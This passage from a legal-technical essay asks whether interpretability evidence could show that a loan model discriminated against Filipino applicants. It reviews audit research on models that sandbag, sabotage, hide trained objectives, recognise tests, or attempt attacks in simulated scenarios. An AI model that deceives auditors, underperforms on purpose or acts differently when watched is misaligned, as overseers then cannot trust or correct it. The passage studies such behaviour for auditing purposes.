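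In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, against 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The institute is doubtful because Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and the drop in attacks isn't enough to tell them apart.

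An NLA might help here, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to find unspoken awareness of testing in Opus 4.6. The investigators would still need to know how often the NLA's output indicates such awareness when nobody is testing the model.

### A description of the refused loan

Suppose the applicant's expert replays the application, runs an NLA on the activation at "Decision:", and gets the description "weighing the applicant's ties to the Philippines, building towards a refusal". The applicant's lawyer will want the jury to see this description because it sounds like a confession.

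The expert should first generate several descriptions and keep only what recurs, then run the NLA on approved applications that contain the same Manila sentence. If "ties to the Philippines" appears in 30% of the descriptions for refused applications and 28% for approved ones (again invented), the phrase probably reflects the text of the application and is almost no evidence of why the model refused. If the figures are 30% and 3%, the phrase is worth investigating. The expert can then patch the activations to test whether they affected the decision, and base the opinion on the result. That result would give a judge much more to assess than the description alone.

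The same applies to a description that helps the lender, such as "concerned about the gap in employment". The lender also can't rely on the model's own explanation instead, because it may change as much as Mythos 5's did.

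## Inferring a lasting disposition

The patching result in the loan case concerned a single application. To support the disposition claim, the applicant needs evidence that the model regularly disfavours people of Filipino origin.

### Conditions, rate and version

A disposition is a lasting tendency of a model to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. An expert who alleges one should state the conditions, how often the behaviour occurs under them and which version of the model the claim covers. "The model is biased against Filipinos" includes none of these. The lender's expert can try to reproduce a more specific claim, such as this one with invented numbers: "With the lender's instructions and a temperature of zero, the version that refused this loan rejects 34% of applications with signs of Filipino origin, and 30% of the same applications when those signs are changed to another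 origin."

A mechanism found in one run doesn't establish a disposition, because the same activations might have made no difference if the form had listed a higher income.

A measured rate doesn't show what caused it. The four-point gap could come from inferred origin, from the cost of sending money home or from phrasing that the model treats as poor English. These explanations predict different results for applicants nobody has tested. If phrasing is the cause, the gap should disappear for Filipinos who write standard English. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally makes the more general point that models with different underlying tendencies can be indistinguishable on a given set of tests.

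### Blind audits

Researchers test whether investigators can find a disposition by planting one in a model without telling the investigators what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. But the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth had neither, so the result doesn't show how much the internal analysis added. A plain text search could have found the training documents that described the flaws the model exploited.

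In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later examined a replica of that model. They used an adapter, a small add-on trained on hundreds of models with known behaviours, to make the replica describe what it had learned. The replica described 16 of its 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them. The loan applicant would not need the objective, since the claim is about what the model does.

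*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test set by the UK AI Security Institute. A team of three or four people received five models. Two had learned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests, and three were harmless but had distracting habits. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and mislabelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. The probes worked better than reading transcripts, but habits such as using double negatives also triggered them.

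Marks and colleagues included no harmless models, so their teams could not have falsely accused one. The false accusations are the more worrying result for a court. When Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on the two sandbaggers, 33.0% of the responses described something like sandbagging. So did 15.8% of the responses from models with other planted behaviours. A single response from a real sandbagger is therefore only about twice as likely to contain such a description as one from those other models.

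An audit at Anthropic was much more successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. One person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these went unnoticed among roughly 2,100 transcripts until the human auditor read the highest-scoring ones. An average refusal gap could likewise hide a strong tendency that affects a small group of applicants.

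### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare investigators' tools. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and also trained every model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

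| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The investigator writes the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
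| Honesty steering | Adds a direction linked to honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. The helper model writes many varied prompts, which the agent did badly by itself. Internal tools helped with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. On these targets, five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession, internal tools did 3.8 points worse than chat.

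Sparse autoencoders helped a lot with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. They raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the text-based tools reached 15. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so if an expert steers the loan model until it admits to bias, that admission may be false too.

Ten guesses is a generous allowance. An agent could succeed with one correct guess and nine false accusations, so a rate of 58% doesn't mean that a tendency it names is real 58% of the time. (Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reached 59% under the same rule.)

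### Features linked to broad misbehaviour

Researchers have sometimes traced a disposition to particular features inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad advice or insecure code, and it began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. One version, fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

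The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to provoke misbehaviour.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure which of 2.1 million features had become more active.
3. They steered the model with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that best controlled the misbehaviour.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

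The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions suppressed the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of responses and returned misbehaving models almost to normal.

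An effect in both directions is good evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't prove a disposition, because the feature can be active when the behaviour is absent. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, yet the models scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. Larger shares of bad examples produced misbehaviour, so a developer would be wise to treat the feature as an early warning. A plaintiff who can show only that the feature is active has shown only a risk of misbehaviour. The OpenAI researchers also acknowledge that their case was fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it readily and were comparing models before and after a brief fine-tuning.

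### Where a tendency came from

The same kind of before-and-after comparison can link a tendency to one stage of training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of 33 models on unrelated web text and took the difference between their average activations at the first five tokens. They then looked for the words closest to this difference, and also added it to the activations while the model was writing. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the model five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

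*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe differences between the activations of two versions of a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the scores that the two versions assign to possible next tokens. It identified more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted, without using prompts aimed at those biases. A judge may be more willing to order disclosure of token scores than access to activations.

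These comparisons show what fine-tuning changed, but the tendency may have begun earlier. Vetter and colleagues traced their features to pre-training text full of villains and domination, so fine-tuning had amplified something the models had already learned. Fine-tuning on the lender's 40,000 past decisions could likewise have amplified a stereotype learned in pre-training. The lender and the developer would then blame each other's training, and both could be right under a but-for test.

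### Planted tendencies and natural ones

Nearly all the success rates above come from tendencies that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting to training texts that all share one subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten of these made the traces much weaker, and ordinary chat training left few or none.

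In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, to look for the quirks. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural tendency would arise, and 16.3% when the model had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

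An expert therefore can't take a detection rate from a published benchmark and apply it to the lender's model. The expert would do better to make test models by altering some of the lender's 40,000 decisions and repeating the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a valid test model must show the behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities and not produce obviously unnatural text or activations.

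Some evidence on natural tendencies comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026). In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, they train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its trainable numbers change. A model that already has the tendency should learn faster. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of its trainable numbers free to change, it reached 64% of the level of this behaviour that full fine-tuning produced. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search of prompts had ever provoked.

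Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. In court, opposing counsel could also make the obvious objection that the expert taught the model to discriminate and then reported that it did. The expert would have to respond by comparing the model with a control that received identical training and learned more slowly.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate test prompts from real users' prompts in all six open models they examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7 for each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that it had recognised a test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted which outputs would show one. The absence of such signs in a model's written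 reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it did not recognise a test. The probes are also imperfect evidence, because benchmark questions differ from users' chats in subject and style as well as in purpose.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add extra notation to its computer code during tests, then used steering to make it behave as it did in ordinary use. Anthropic also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been deliberately trained to act differently during tests, away from features related to testing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this sometimes increased misaligned responses.

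If steering changes a model's behaviour, that may not mean the model had been behaving well only because it suspected a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a steering direction can overlap with the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, and so change the behaviour directly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that features for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, raised signs of test awareness about as much as features for scheming did.

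A simpler remedy for the loan expert is to test the model on real past applications in the lender's own format, with small edits. If the model refuses unedited copies as often as it did in the lender's logs, it probably isn't treating the test differently from real use.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose the lender's expert searches for bias and finds none. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a bias before the search and $s$ the detection rate, meaning how often the search finds a bias that is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a bias remains after it finds nothing is

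$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}$$

Take even odds at the start. On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a failed search at that rate lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. At 58%, it falls to 30%. It takes a detection rate of 95% to bring it down to 5%. (The starting odds are for the jury, as with a probe.)

If a behaviour never appears in 300 independent tests, its rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. That result doesn't show how the model behaves under conditions the expert didn't test, and a model can have a tendency that appears only with one particular instruction. Kane and colleagues planted five such tendencies in models, and ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish those models from harmless ones.

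### Does the model disfavour Filipino applicants?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on paired versions of up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, changing one attribute at a time and counting how often the decision flipped. Five models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 points. The main results include only factors that the models rarely gave as reasons.

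The applicant can use the method but not the findings, because every racial or ethnic bias it detected favoured the minority group. A general-purpose model's record doesn't show what the version the lender uses learned from the lender's loan officers.

The applicant's expert could take 2,000 of the lender's past applications and prepare two versions of each. One has a Filipino name and a monthly payment to Manila, and the other has a name and city that suggest a different origin, with the same payment and equally fluent English. Suppose the model refuses only the Filipino version in 130 pairs and only the other version in 50 (invented numbers). The gap is

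$$\frac{130-50}{2000}=4\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. If origin made no difference, the 180 mismatched pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance far less than once in a million experiments. An expert who tests 20 different signs of origin needs a stricter threshold for each, because at the usual 5% level there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant when none matters. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of attributes.

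The expert can then look for the mechanism behind the rate by patching all 130 refused applications, not just the disputed one. If replacing the activations that represent apparent origin turns 104 refusals into approvals, and changes of the same size elsewhere turn only 6, inferred origin is a much better explanation than the cost of the payments. The expert should again use several names and cities, and can test the training claim by running the same pairs through the developer's original model.

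Arcuschin and colleagues treat a factor detected this way as a candidate for further audit, "not as a finding of discrimination". The expert should likewise testify only that the model disfavours these applications under the stated conditions.

If the mismatched pairs had instead split 90 to 90, the lender's expert could testify that any average gap is probably smaller than 1.3 points in either direction. To support that, the expert should plant a small bias in a copy of the model and confirm that the same test finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues ran a similar check using secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and detected 85% of those biases. The lender's expert should also report the gap separately for groups such as applicants with low incomes or short work histories, because a bias against Filipinos in one group and in their favour in another could average out to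 zero.

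## Measuring error rates and agreement between experts

Planting biases in a model and counting how many a test finds gives a detection rate, such as the 85% for paired loan applications. A court needs a detection rate for patching or circuit analysis too, along with a false alarm rate and an estimate of how often two competent experts would agree. Forensic scientists have already argued over how to get such numbers for fingerprints, bullets and bite marks.

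### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2016, the president's council of science advisers (PCAST) published a review, co-chaired by Eric Lander, of methods for matching a trace from a crime scene to its source. The council set two requirements for these methods.

Foundational validity means that suitable studies have shown a method to be repeatable (an examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, each at a known rate that is good enough for the intended use. Validity as applied, which PCAST intended to correspond to condition (d) of Rule 702, means that the particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in this case.

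Experience can't replace error-rate studies. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST pointed out, this assumes that every mistake was discovered. An interpretability expert with a hundred past analyses of commercial models has the same problem, because nobody told the expert which of them were wrong.

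PCAST's remedy is the black-box study, in which researchers know the true answer for every sample and the examiners don't. The black box here is the examiner's judgement, not an AI model. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) gave 173 volunteer examiners bullets and cartridge cases from known guns. In the 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 20, correctly ruled one out in 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive.

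The false-positive rate is 0.7% if inconclusive answers count in the total, and 2.0% (20 out of 981) if they don't. PCAST recommends the second figure for juries. In its extreme example, a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests has an error rate of 1% by the first calculation, although every definite answer was wrong.

Inconclusive answers are also evidence, though a juror would probably take "inconclusive" to mean neutral. The examiners in this study gave that answer about three times as often when the bullets came from different guns (65%) as when they came from the same gun (20%).

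Error rates also varied widely between examiners, which the average doesn't show. With bullets, 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors, while the worst wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching pairs. The volunteers knew they were in a study, and 256 people had initially expressed interest, so weaker examiners may have chosen not to take part. The researchers worked for the FBI, but PCAST wants people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee such studies.

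The US Department of Justice rejected PCAST's claim that only black-box studies can establish error rates for these methods. An interpretability expert could add that PCAST expressly excluded methods for assessing causation, and that the use claim is about causation. Patching also has an advantage over fingerprint comparison, because the expert can edit the application and check whether the model's answer changes as expected from the patching result. This tests one result but doesn't show how often the method fails, and it is hard to see how to measure that without cases with known answers.

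### Bullet lead: a good measurement and a bad inference

From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI compared the chemistry of bullets when it had no gun to examine. Examiners measured seven elements, including antimony and copper, in a bullet from the crime scene and in a suspect's unused cartridges. If they couldn't tell the bullets apart, they testified that they probably came from the same source, in some cases the same box.

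The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found that the chemical method was the best available, but it was unclear what a match meant. One uniform batch of lead could make between 12,000 and 35 million small-calibre bullets, and one box could contain bullets from up to 14 chemical groups. Nobody knew how often separate batches had the same composition by coincidence, or how manufacturers' bullets were distributed across the country. The available data therefore did not support testimony that a bullet came from a particular box.

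The committee would still have allowed examiners to testify that a match made it more likely that two bullets came from the same batch. It also criticised the matching rules, and learned that examiners had apparently replaced the FBI's documented rule with an unwritten one. The FBI stopped using the technique in 2005 but continued to defend its scientific foundation, with some justification on the chemistry alone.

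Patching could fail in court for the same reason. Two laboratories that run the same patch on the same weights should get nearly the same number, and both can be correct. But inferring "the model used national origin" from "this replacement lowered the refusal score by 2.7" requires separate evidence, just as inferring a box from a composition did. The forensic chapter of the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) contains a similar warning about methods that are valid for a modest purpose, such as showing that two bullets came from the same model of gun, when an examiner uses them to identify a particular gun.

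### How often two analysts would disagree

The most direct evidence on whether interpretability results are reproducible is discouraging. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what happens when two competent analysts use the same model and software but choose different, equally defensible settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was choosing the right name to complete a sentence, for which Wang and colleagues had found a 26-head circuit.

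Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the activations that replace the ones an analyst removes, the measure of performance and the sample of sentences. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before starting the main run. One of the seven search methods crashed every time because of a fault in the software library. That left 15,840 combinations of settings, which Mahale calls specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold and 8,279 did not.

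A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine possible statements occurred.

The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements. If $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ the number that give statement $c$, it is

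$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose five of ten analysts say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. The two agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them and disagree in the other 62, so the flip rate is 62 out of 90, or 69%.

Mahale measured a flip rate of 73.2%. If nine statements had been equally common, the rate would have been about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts the first on both points.

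These figures also set a minimum for the error rate. Across all sizes, 47.9% of the specifications placed the behaviour in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in the middle. If the behaviour is mainly in one of those places, at least 52% of the specifications were wrong.

Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if the commonest version accounts for a large enough share of the specifications:

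$$\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. A tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement, about twice what Mahale found. Agreement reached 73% for the simplest statement Mahale tried, which had only two possible versions.

An obvious reply is that the profession could agree on settings. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain:

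| What every analyst does the same way | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of sentences | 73.1% |
| Replacement of removed activations | 70.1% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Even the last figure makes agreement look somewhat higher than it is, because circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which made up over a third of the total, all produced the same statement. Among pairs of same-size circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, 34% to 58% disagreed.

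### How far Mahale's result goes

In Mahale's comparison at equal size, discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% and random circuits 42.3%. The discovered circuits therefore do carry information about the model, although the order was reversed between 500 and 2,000 connections. The lender's lawyer might conclude that circuits are no better than random collections of connections, because random circuits had a flip rate of only 67.7% over all sizes together. But large random circuits lower that figure, because they touch every component of the model and so always yield the same statement.

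Makou and colleagues' finding suggests another objection, that different-looking circuits may carry out the same mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The circuits had similar success rates but succeeded on different sentences, so they weren't interchangeable.

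Mahale's range of defensible choices may be too generous. Accuracy was as low as 51% at the small end of the range, about the same as guessing between two names, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. A careful expert would probably reject a circuit that performs no better than chance. Requiring circuits to work reasonably well before anyone interprets them might remove some of the disagreement.

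The study also covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The 73% figure is for statements about GPT-2's layers, so it is weak evidence of how often experts would disagree over whether a loan model used national origin.

But the loan expert can use the same procedure. The expert would list every reasonable choice of layers, comparison cities and replacement method, run all the combinations and report how many support the opinion. If, hypothetically, 228 of 240 did, the most common conclusion would have a share of 95% and the flip rate would be 9.5%. The opposing expert should be able to add combinations, because whoever writes the list could leave out unfavorable ones. Agreement still wouldn't prove accuracy, because all 240 analyses could share one mistake, such as using comparison cities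 that differ from Manila in the cost of sending money there.

### How much the data changes a circuit

Analysts who agree on every setting can still get different circuits if they use different sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights. They used bootstrapping to make 100 new datasets, picking sentences at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each.

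The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, meaning they shared 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799. The Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2, which is a bad sign for analysing models hundreds of times larger.

Changing the settings had a much bigger effect in some cases. On a task that involved predicting a later year, one Llama circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Yet the two failed to match the full model's answers about equally often, on 20% and 19% of examples. An expert therefore couldn't have told from a faithfulness score that another analyst would find a quite different circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its overlap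 averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

Part of their analysis helps the loan applicant. An analyst can calculate exactly the effect of patching one component on one input, given a particular altered version of that input. Much of the instability comes from using fast approximations, averaging over many inputs and choosing a cut-off. An expert who patches only the disputed application, without approximations, avoids most of that. The expert could not safely generalise from the result to other applications, because even the exact effect of a connection varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its average.

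### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can measure a method's accuracy only on a model whose mechanism they already know. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included such a model in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They trained it to choose names using a circuit they had specified in advance, then checked whether each search method ranked the connections in that circuit above the others. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

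Exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28, worse than guessing. This was surprising because on GPT-2 the same method had produced the circuits that best matched the full model's behaviour on this task. The researchers suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow, or that testing connections separately misses the effects of changing several together. A method's success on one model therefore did not guarantee that it would work on another.

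MIB also tests whether a method can locate a particular concept in ordinary models, whose mechanisms nobody knows. In Llama 3.1, a method called distributed alignment search located the answer to multiple-choice science questions well enough that, at the best layer, 99% of predictions about the effect of swapping it were correct. For the digit carried in addition, the figure was 65%. The lower score could mean that the method failed or that Llama doesn't add by carrying digits, and one can't tell which without knowing how Llama adds.

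The benchmark keeps some test data private, so researchers can't tune their methods to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several search methods and dropping components with unstable effects worked particularly well. This is some evidence that better engineering can reduce the disagreement. But the benchmark scores how well a method ranks connections, and an expert witness would need to know how often the method leads to false conclusions.

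### Models with nothing to find

The random-weights check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for attributions is also an easy way to look for false positives in other analyses. Any finding about how a model with random weights treats Filipinos, for example, is false. Researchers call such findings "dead salmon" artifacts, after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show activity because the analysis tested many points without correcting for chance.

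*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists random models and scrambled labels among the checks an auditor should look for. An analysis that finds a "national origin circuit" in a random model is worthless. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a random model is so unlike a working one that even a poor method might tell them apart. A harder test would use a trained loan model that detects national origin but whose decisions don't depend on it.

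Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing standards because peer review hasn't been enough. In one example, two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

Some researchers propose a public platform for posting replications, criticisms and failed experiments, and would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, which would be very useful in cross-examination. They say nobody should rely on such a system until it has been tested and refined, and that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. There is therefore no agreed protocol yet that an expert could be accused of breaking.

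### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured how often trained analysts, working blind, reach false conclusions about why a model made a particular decision. The blind audits of planted tendencies come closest, but they concern dispositions and use few models. A study for the loan case could go like this:

1. The organisers choose one claim to test, that inferred national origin changed the model's decision on a given application.
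2. They train copies of an open model on invented loan decisions. Half the copies penalise apparent Filipino origin. The rest don't, and include difficult cases, such as a model that penalises every payment abroad.
3. They write the test applications themselves. Since they know every sign of origin in each one, they can remove them all and confirm the true answer from the model's decision.
4. Someone with no stake in the result hands out the models under code numbers. Neither the analysts nor anyone they talk to knows the answers.
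5. The analysts follow a protocol that fixes the layers, replacements and thresholds before the first trial.
6. They answer "used", "not used" or "inconclusive" each time, and the organisers publish every answer.
7. Several analysts receive the same cases, to measure reproducibility. Some cases go back to the same analyst under a new number, to measure repeatability.

The analysts should also load the models and replay the records themselves. PCAST notes that in DNA analysis, human and technical failures can be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. A similar failure in interpretability might be loading the wrong version of the weights, which a study that supplies ready-made activations would not detect.

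### How many trials it would take

Suppose that the analysts make no false accusations in $n$ independent trials on models that didn't use national origin. The error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not show up in a short study. The usual upper 95% limit is the rate $p$ at which a run with no errors would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

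| Trials with no false positives | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If testing produces no false positives, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An expert who finds none in 300 trials should therefore say that the rate could be as high as 1%, not that it is zero. One false positive in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

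The 300 trials may not be independent. If they are 30 applications on each of ten models, a method that misreads one model may be wrong in all 30 applications to that model. In the worst case the study has only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%. Adding models is therefore much more useful than adding applications per model. Producing hundreds of models is feasible, since Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on about that many.

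The results will probably include some errors and many inconclusive answers. Here is an invented set:

| True answer | "Used" | Inconclusive | "Not used" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin changed the decision | 210 | 75 | 15 | 300 |
| Origin did not change it | 6 | 114 | 180 | 300 |

The false-positive rate is 2% of all trials, or 3.2% of those with a definite answer. Leaving out the inconclusive answers also raises sensitivity from 70% to 93%. An expert could mislead a jury by including inconclusive answers when calculating the false-positive rate but leaving them out when calculating sensitivity, so the jury should see the whole table.

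An answer of "used" is 35 times as likely when origin changed the decision as when it did not (70% divided by 2%). An inconclusive answer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, so it slightly favours the lender. These ratios describe the average analyst in the study. A particular witness may be much worse, as the firearms examiners showed, so the loan expert should take the same test before analysing the disputed application.

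### From built models to the lender's model

The lender's lawyer will object that none of the 600 trials involved the lender's model. PCAST requires test samples to resemble real cases, and says that error rates for clean, complete fingerprints are irrelevant to smudged ones.

Models built for testing are probably easier to analyze than real ones. Szablewski and colleagues found, using activation oracles, that planted tendencies are often easier to detect than ones that arise more naturally. Circuits were less stable in the larger models that Méloux and colleagues tested, and even those were tiny by commercial standards. A real loan model may also rely only slightly on national origin and combine it with a dozen other factors.

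The best option is to use retrained copies of the lender's own model, as in testing for a disposition. If the court allows this, the expert can plant biases of several strengths in them and have analysts examine the copies blind. The copies would share the disputed model's size, design and most of its learned behaviour, but they could differ from it in how they came to use national origin.

If the expert can't train copies, a study on open models of several sizes would at least show whether the false-positive rate changes with size. If the rate stays near 2% from one billion to 70 billion weights, there is some reason to expect a similar rate in a somewhat larger model. If it climbs from 2% to 9%, the judge has a reason not to accept the average rate.

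The expert can also get some known answers from the lender's model without training anything. The expert would write new applications, remove every sign of origin from them, and keep those whose refusal score doesn't change. Origin had no overall effect on these, so an analyst who says it changed the decision has reported a false positive. The analyst might have correctly detected two internal effects that cancel out, but the claim under test is about the decision. Three hundred such applications would still involve only one model, but that matters less here because the court is asking about that model.

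## Applying the rules of admissibility

A blind study would give the expert an error rate, but a judge would still have to decide whether the testimony meets Rule 702. No court appears to have ruled on whether a jury may hear an expert on probes, circuits or activations, although many trial court rulings on experts go unpublished. In a related dispute in August 2026, authors in a proposed class action asked a federal judge in San Francisco to admit an expert's opinion that an AI model had memorised their works and styles. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports their argument that the expert easily meets the standard and that using a language model in the tests is no reason to exclude the opinion.

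Baker and Hobart's chapter on AI in the federal courts' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) leaves judges to examine each system on its own facts. In the manual's discussion of Rule 702, the National Academies write that expert opinion helps a court "when properly validated", but interpretability lacks validation more than anything else.

A judge will therefore probably compare the loan expert's methods with others that courts have already admitted or excluded. The lender would cite a case about brain scans, and the applicant would cite two about DNA software.

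### Brain scans as lie detectors

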